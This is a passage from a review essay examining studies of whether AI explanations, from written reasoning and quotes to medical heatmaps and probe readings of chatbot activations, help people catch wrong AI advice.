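Making people think before they can accept advice might keep them from accepting it too easily. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such measures, called *cognitive forcing functions*, on a task about food in photographs. One was to make people wait before they saw the explanation. These measures reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), these measures also made people accept fewer correct recommendations. Forcing people to think can therefore make them accept less advice, whether it is right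 or wrong, just as explanations can make them accept more.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a reasonable choice. A person with AI advice can do the task herself, check the advice or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. Roughly, she will check if

$$c_{\text{check}} < c_{\text{task}} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{check}} < q\,B$$

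where the *c* terms are the effort of checking the advice and of doing the task, *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong and *B* is what she gains by being right. For example, if a correct answer pays 30 cents and the advice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, checking is worth at most 6 cents of effort. If the advice is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, checking is worth 0.6 cents. People would therefore check less as models improve, even though the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot and more serious.

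On this account, explanations failed in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone who wants to check a written argument about a passage has to read the passage anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The explanation was a path marked on the maze. It didn't change overreliance in easy mazes. In harder mazes, where following the path was much easier than searching for one, people with the explanation overrelied less than people who saw only the answer. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers.

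Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant. They compare a marked path through a maze to a solution to an NP-complete problem, which may take very long to find but is quick to check. When a model predicts whether someone will reoffend, a list of the facts that influenced the prediction doesn't let anyone check whether it is right.

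Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, which they sort by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and AI system together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all 5 results where the explanation allowed verification, but in only 3 of the other 24. Those 3 came from tasks where people did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing how the studies had turned out. Most of the failures also involved the same kind of explanation, a score for how much each fact mattered, so the table can't show whether the problem was that people couldn't verify the answer or some other weakness of those scores.

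The easy mazes are a problem for the simplest form of the claim. The marked path let people verify the answer in every maze, but it reduced overreliance only where it saved them enough work. Verifiability is probably necessary for many tasks but isn't sufficient, and the effort account explains why. Fok and Weld do allow for degrees of verifiability, and note that some explanations can confirm only one kind of answer. For example, a path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

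Both accounts can explain why the apartment coefficients didn't help, since they neither showed the true price nor made it easier to estimate. Neither directly explains why people did worse with them, unless we add that evidence takes up attention even when it is no use for checking. The confidence scores are also hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. A score of 60 per cent suggests that a recommendation deserves a second look, even though it doesn't let anyone verify that a review is negative. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw recommendations without scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scores.

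### Rating facts with an assistant

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested assistance for people rating whether a model's statements are true, a task AI companies already pay people to do. They collected 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and had careful raters establish the correct verdicts. They also built an AI rater that searches the web, picks out quotes, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and an ordinary human rater 75.1 per cent.

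People struggle to improve on a system that is better than they are. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams often do worse than the better party alone, and that people can add more when they are the better party. Citing this result, Jain and colleagues kept the AI rater's verdicts where it was confident and used people's verdicts on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

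The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. The raters judged sentences from a pool of 611 that included these 280. One group worked unassisted, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. On the 280 sentences, unassisted raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Raters who saw only the search results and the quotes were right 73.3 per cent of the time, and no other version significantly improved accuracy.

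When the AI rater was right, the groups who saw its reasoning and verdicts were up to 86 per cent accurate, compared with 71.3 per cent for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Showing only the quotes raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent when the AI rater was right. It did no measurable harm when the AI rater was wrong, as raters who saw the quotes were 64.0 per cent accurate and unassisted raters 61.5 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Part of the reason may be that a quote can be accurate even when the AI rater draws the wrong verdict from it.

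This fits Fok and Weld's account well, since a rater can check a quote against the sentence but can only trust or distrust a verdict. The results are less encouraging for debate. One group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts and was no more or less accurate than unassisted raters, whether the AI rater's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the group may have ignored both outputs.

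When the researchers combined the AI rater's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the quotes, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3 per cent. With votes from unassisted people, accuracy was 89.3 per cent, so the quotes raised overall accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The benefit to raters didn't last. In a later round, after raters from the same pool had practised, their unassisted accuracy on the full set was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. The quotes no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the version with the AI rater's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. The effort account can explain why the quotes stopped helping, because practised raters can find their own sources more easily. A short trial of internal evidence could therefore show a benefit that disappears once evaluators have practised.

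### Answers that people can't check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who, unlike Jain and colleagues' raters, could not look things up. The 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and saw one of five versions of the material.

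| What participants saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) | Responses calling the explanation helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | not asked |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 72.4 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 64.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 56.5 |

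Participants rated the one-sided argument highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how R1 reached the answer. Participants gave the lowest rating to the full reasoning, the only version R1 had produced on the way to its answer. They also accepted the most wrong answers when they were shown the one-sided argument.

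Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, and that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear. The gap between right and wrong answers was larger with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning did as well as the two-sided arguments. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent. It was 43.9 per cent with one-sided arguments and 40.9 per cent with two-sided arguments.

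The groups are also small. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, the rise from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent is about four more mistakes in a hundred judgments. That could easily be chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The experiment gives better evidence that a high helpfulness rating doesn't guarantee better judgments than it does that any particular format misleads people. When participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly, so dissatisfaction with the reasoning seems to have been a useful warning.

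The participants who said they did not know how to solve a problem most resemble an evaluator judging a model more capable than they are. They were right 46.7 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer, 51.2 per cent with the one-sided argument, 56.7 per cent with both sides and 58.9 per cent with the full reasoning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even with the full reasoning they did only 8.9 percentage points better than chance. If the improvement is real, it is evidence against the strictest reading of Fok and Weld, because these people could not have verified the answers but still became more accurate.

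### The formats people prefer

How reasoning is laid out can also affect what people notice. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 participants recruited in university classes. They took problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then put one error into some of the written solutions. Participants had to say whether there was an error and where.

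| Format | Preferred overall (%) | Errors located (%) | False alarms on correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0 | 60.0 | 12.5 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22.0 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0.0 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Plan followed by solution | 26.0 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| Ordered smaller problems | 22.0 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| Reusable template | 14.0 | 52.2 | 17.4 |

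People found little more than half of the errors when they read the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, but nearly all of them when they read plain steps. A plan makes a solution look organised, but readers have to get through more text before they reach the step that matters. The researchers generated each format with a different prompt, so differences in length and wording may explain some of the results.

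These percentages are also based on few judgments. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format received 50 verdicts, divided between altered and correct solutions. If half of the solutions were correct, the lowest false-alarm rate would represent about two mistakes and the highest about five. The difference between the plan and the plain steps in how many errors people located is harder to attribute to chance.

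People's preferences were partly informative. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, the most common choice was plain steps, which did work best. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the largest group (13 of the 50) chose the ordered smaller problems, which came second on that measure but had the most false alarms. Evaluators' answers to a specific question about finding mistakes may be more useful than their general opinion of a display.

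Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch with a format designed for checking. The format divided solutions to maths word problems into self-contained steps, and users could click on a step to see what it depended on. Each of the 80 participants judged four solutions, two of which were wrong. Those who used the new format rated it significantly easier to use and more useful than those who saw ordinary reasoning rated theirs. They judged 62 per cent of solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary format, but this difference was not significant. The new format made solutions about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the clearer layout.

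### From written explanations to internal evidence

The studies with language models all showed people text, not probe scores or attribution graphs, so they can't establish whether internal evidence would help. Unlike a probe score, a model's written argument comes from a system trained to produce text that people like. But feature explanations and natural-language autoencoders present internal evidence as fluent sentences, which could easily convince readers for the same reasons that written arguments do.

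The difficulty of judging advice carries over more directly, because it depends on the person as much as on the evidence. A feature list takes effort to read and can distract evaluators from the case itself, and those who like the list may accept more answers whether or not they are right. Researchers therefore have to report evaluators' verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, and compare them with the verdicts of people who see only the model's output and a confidence score.

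Fok and Weld argue, more specifically, that how a model reached an answer is largely irrelevant to whether a person can judge that answer. Internal evidence usually describes how the model reached it. If a graph shows that a user's opinion led the model to say hydrogen, the evaluator learns that the model had a bad reason, but the answer could still be right. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, and they accept that an accurate account of a model's reasoning may help someone debug the model or predict how it will behave elsewhere, which is closer to judging the model itself.

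Internal evidence could also make a single answer easier to check. If a probe marked the doubtful claims in a long report, as in the earlier example of 40 claims, an evaluator would know which claim to look up first. The marks wouldn't prove any claim right or wrong. She would use them much as Jain and colleagues' raters used their quotes, to decide what to verify, and then check the facts to find out whether the model was right.

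## Do heatmaps make clinicians more accurate?

Unlike most of the written arguments in the previous section, heatmaps come from a model's own activations and gradients. Hundreds of clinicians have tried them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. In 37 of them, the explanation was a heatmap or another score for parts of the input. Medicine should be a good setting for heatmaps, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it herself. But 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

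### From an X-ray to a coloured map

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a score for pneumonia, *F(x)*, where *x* is the list of pixel brightnesses. The simplest heatmap shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Software runs the X-ray through the network, works backwards from the score to calculate this gradient for every pixel, and colours the pixels with the largest values red. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out that such a map doesn't distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from those that count against it. A red patch could therefore mark something that lowered the pneumonia score.

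A gradient also measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a spot on an X-ray brightens from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 beyond that. At a brightness of 4, the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the spot blank even though the spot produced the whole score.

*Integrated gradients* fixes this by starting from a baseline image *x′*, often a black one, and turning it gradually into the real X-ray. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way, then multiplies by how far the pixel has changed:

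$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives 1, the full score. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a pixel that is black in the X-ray always gets a score of zero, even if it is part of a dark area that indicates disease, such as air around a collapsed lung.

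The most common method in clinical studies is *Grad-CAM*, which 20 of the 51 studies used. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has become a coarse grid. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a network that turns a 320 × 320 X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 channels, meaning 1,024 numbers for each cell. Grad-CAM gives each channel *k* a weight, α, equal to the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel. It then multiplies each activation *A* by its channel's weight, adds up the results in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

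$$L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

In a made-up example with two channels weighted 0.5 and −1, a cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets a total of 1 and appears on the map. A cell with activations of 1 and 2 gets −1.5 and stays blank, so the reader can't see that it counted against pneumonia. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray so that each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which is why these maps look like soft patches.

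### Maps from a network with random weights

A map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for this, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and then redraws the map. If a method's map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A gradient map does change in a two-pixel model with the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, because the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂).

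Some heatmap methods don't reliably reflect what a network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two of them, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both of which alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. A doctor using either one could get much the same heatmap from a network that had learned nothing about lungs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity-check results depend on the images and the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. A method that fails the sanity check on one set of images may therefore still be informative on another.

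Methods that don't modify the gradients have done better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from all of them changed when the model's weights were randomised. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. Grad-CAM, the most widely used clinical method, also passed when Chapagai and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays. Randomising only the final layer reduced the average correlation to 0.03. But a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do, and researchers seldom have a correct map to compare it with.

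### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers have no correct maps to check heatmaps against, so they have often compared them with the areas that radiologists mark. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes two of these studies, both on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested how well eight methods located pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and concluded that the use of such maps in medicine needs more scrutiny. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' markings. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

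Chapagai and colleagues obtained similar results with newly trained networks. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5 per cent of the time for one network and 38.1 per cent for another. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time. The networks' results also varied widely between diseases. For the better network, the brightest point fell inside the outline for 96 per cent of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but for 5 per cent of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

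Maps of three-dimensional scans can be worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, and five said they fully distrusted the model.

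A heatmap can disagree with a radiologist and still describe the network correctly. *MedicalPatchNet* gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole heart, but the network may need only its edges to tell that it is too big. The paper also describes a thought experiment about fractures, in which one heatmap highlights bones and another highlights the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. A radiologist would find the first map more sensible, but if the network had learned to use the marker, the second would be accurate, and the evaluator would need to see it.

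### A plausible map beside a wrong diagnosis

Even an accurate heatmap shows only which pixels influenced the network's diagnosis, not how the network interpreted them. It can therefore highlight the same region whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how much this matters on 25,554 X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. For each map they calculated its *enrichment*:

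$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 90 per cent of a map's total falls inside a chest that covers 60 per cent of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. A sensible-looking map should have an enrichment well above 1. If sensible maps accompany correct diagnoses, a correct positive finding should usually have higher enrichment than a wrong one. The table shows how often the correct finding had the higher enrichment for one network, and how often it had the higher confidence, measured by how far the network's score was above the threshold for reporting a disease. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

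| Where the X-rays came from | Correct finding had higher enrichment (%) | Correct finding had higher confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, United States | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| Stanford Hospital, United States | 48.7 | 60.7 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 61.8 | 68.5 |

In a detector set up at the training hospital, combining enrichment with confidence never improved on confidence alone by more than 1.1 points, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Among findings of similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi. A rule learned at the training hospital therefore adjusted for enrichment in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

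The network made enough mistakes for a good warning to be valuable. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of its positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half it was more confident about reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3 per cent.

Chapagai and colleagues explain the poor result by the way a confident mistake arises. The network reports a disease that isn't there because something in the chest resembles it, so the map highlights the chest as it would for a real case. For this network, the Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed, *M*, also adds up to the score itself:

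$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

Here *z* is the score, *b* is a constant and *HW* is the number of cells in the grid. The map spreads the score over the image, so it isn't independent evidence about the diagnosis.

Enrichment measures only whether the map is on the chest, so it would miss a patch on the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test human readers. Readers can also be wrong to reject a diagnosis because of its map. In one case in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), all eight readers first called a breast lesion benign, but the AI system correctly classified it as malignant. Seven readers thought the map focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. The researchers picked this case to illustrate mistakes, and the readers might have kept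 their diagnosis even without the map.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a related difficulty among radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation helped them check individual lesions, but it didn't let them check how the system had used those lesions to assign a stage.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

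*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 222 physicians on chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Some of the advice came with an annotation on the X-ray showing where the condition was. The annotations improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 per cent. Radiologists improved by 3.41 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are close, so the study is weak evidence that annotations help one group more than the other.

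All of the advice in the study was correct, so an annotation that only made physicians agree with it more often would also have improved their accuracy. The study measures only the share of right answers that people accept, which is the first of the two fractions in the previous section's formula.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some cases with an ordinary AI model and others with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heatmaps. Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time on cases without AI.

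| AI model | Accuracy with prediction only (%) | Accuracy with prediction and heatmap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

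These heatmaps showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted in a case of suspected pneumonia had good reason to distrust the prediction. The heatmaps met the first condition for uplift because they contained information that the prediction didn't, but clinicians either failed to read it or gave it too little weight.

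Two other experiments that Ud Din and colleagues describe suggest that this wasn't limited to one set of maps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps, with or without additional numbers, didn't reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the maps by hand, so a flaw in an algorithm such as Grad-CAM can't explain the result. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, so the explanations couldn't be relied on to warn them.

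### How much the heatmap adds to the prediction

Reviews can make heatmaps look more successful than they are. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as finding a positive effect on clinicians' decisions, but some of those studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI. For example, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not significant. When the explanations led neurosurgeons to change their answers, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

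*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* compares AI with an explanation to AI without one. Explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and reduced it in 2.

More detail can also make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly elaborate advice about breast cancer, starting with the AI's suggestion and adding confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location. Clinicians were most accurate with the simplest version, according to Ud Din and colleagues. Carlile and colleagues (2020) found that 45 physicians who used an AI system with Grad-CAM on real patients in an emergency department didn't change their diagnoses. But Liu and colleagues (2025) reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres that used real-time explanations.

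Some of the best results come from studies that can't isolate the heatmap's effect. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. But because the heatmaps always came second, some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same images again.

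A larger study of melanoma, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's predictions and later with its explanations as well. The explanations named signs that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where they appeared. Average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone saw the explanations on the second pass, so some of the gain may again have come from familiarity.

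### Confidence without accuracy

Researchers often report that explanations make clinicians more confident or more trusting of the system, but neither result shows that their decisions have improved. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, annotations improved accuracy overall but changed physicians' confidence by no more than about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Telling radiologists that the advice came from an AI system instead of a human colleague raised their confidence by 0.32 points but had no significant effect on their accuracy.

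Confidence can also rise equally for right and wrong answers. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Gallée and colleagues (2024) in which explanations based on visual attributes and typical examples made six readers more confident both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When the AI is wrong, this is bad for the patient, because a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs.

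Yet researchers sometimes cite clinicians' confidence as a reason to adopt these systems. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that explainable AI increased trust and confidence among 116 clinicians. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* cites this result as support for using explainable systems in patient care. Trust that falls when the AI is wrong would be a better sign. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* mentions two studies in which explanations of wrong answers made clinicians trust the system less.

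Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only 6 explicitly measured whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and only 2 found that they did. Neither of those 2 relied on an ordinary heatmap. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis.

### Reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue against using explanations to justify individual predictions. As Chapagai and colleagues summarise the argument, an explanation produced after the fact offers false reassurance about a particular patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch over the lung has to work out for herself how it led to the prediction. She will naturally assume the reasoning of a competent radiologist, though the network may have done something quite different. This objection doesn't rule out studying many maps at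 once to find bugs in a model, since a pattern across hundreds of patients doesn't depend on a doctor's interpretation of one picture.

Some studies have still found benefits for some readers. A heatmap could help without justifying the AI's answer if it drew attention to a spot that the reader can then judge for herself. This fits the gain among non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study, who have less practice at searching an X-ray. On the most difficult X-ray in that study, annotations seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The idea also fits the earlier finding that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. The benefit depends on the AI marking the right spot and the reader recognising what is there.

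Explanations that name what the system detected may be easier to check than a coloured patch. Ud Din and colleagues compare three small studies of prostate MRI. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, heatmaps and similar methods either didn't improve lesion detection or were rated poorly because they marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately using interactive explanations based on medical concepts. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the format alone. The melanoma system studied by Chanda and colleagues also named the signs it had detected, and a dermatologist can look at a mole to see whether its border is irregular. Feature explanations for a language model also name things, but an evaluator can't check a label in the same way by looking at an activation.

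## Do readings from inside a chatbot help people judge it?

Very few researchers have shown people readings from a language model's activations and recorded how those people used them. The main studies so far gave ordinary chatbot users simple readings, either a guess about the user or a score for a trait such as empathy or sycophancy. The doctors could check their heatmaps against the X-ray, but these users had no equivalent way to check the readings.

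### What the chatbot infers about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, put a panel beside an ordinary chat window. The panel displayed what the chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, had apparently inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. To get a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's latest message. A probe for each category then converts the activations *h* at the end of that sentence into a probability:

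$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot h}}$$

Here θ is the list of weights the probe learned in training. If the dot product is 0, the panel shows 50 per cent, and if it is 2, the panel shows 88 per cent.

The probes were trained on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender and so on. On new conversations of the same kind, they picked the right category 94 to 98 per cent of the time. With real people, the panel was right 78 per cent of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. Over all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4 per cent) than about women (58.6 per cent).

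Nineteen people tried the system, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. For one task they had only the chat window, for another they also had the panel, and for a third they could change the panel's readings and have the chatbot answer again.

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot inferred things about them at all, or that it did so this accurately. Nearly half found biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to "low", and got an eight-day itinerary. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The chatbot kept recommending dresses to another man, who had not mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that it was treating him as a woman. The reading was wrong about his gender but correctly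 showed what the model had assumed. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this.

Most of these discoveries came from the controls, though, not from the readings alone. Changing a setting and comparing the answers is an experiment on the model's behaviour, and a user could run a similar one by typing "I don't have much money" and asking again. Five participants said they preferred the controls to rewriting their prompts, but the study didn't test whether the controls exposed more bias than rewriting would.

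The study by Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the panel helped people judge answers better. Participants never had to decide whether an answer was acceptable, and there was no correct verdict to compare their decisions with. The study mostly measured attitudes. People strongly wanted to see the panel (6.11 out of 7), though five found it uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel was right about them, which is a poor guide to whether an exercise plan is any good. Others lost trust when they saw how the chatbot stereotyped them. The researchers built the system to collect reactions and ideas from users, and 19 people may be enough for that.

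### Designing a chatbot with a trait display

Readings about the model itself are closer to what an evaluator needs. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Forty-two saw a circular chart of the chatbot's likely traits before they talked to it. The rest saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

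The scores behind the chart come from the method that the first section described for sycophancy, which gives a direction *b* for each trait. The researchers took the activation *a* at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the user's instructions and measured how far it points in that direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of *b*. In the first section's invented example, the direction was (2, −1) and a new activation of (4, 1) gave a dot product of 7. The length of (2, −1) is √5, or about 2.24, so the score is 7 / 2.24, or about 3.1. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that instructions designed to bring out a trait as strongly as possible scored 1 and those designed to bring out its opposite scored −1.

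To check the scores, the researchers had another model write instructions asking for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only a little over half for sycophancy and 34 per cent for hallucination. The chart is therefore least dependable for judging whether the chatbot will make things up.

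Before the chart appeared, all 80 participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more honesty and empathy, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people need such a chart, but note that the coarse rating scale may have pushed the predictions to extremes. Because nobody repeated the predictions after seeing the chart, the study can't show whether it corrected them.

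The chart made no measurable difference to what people built. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. People still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

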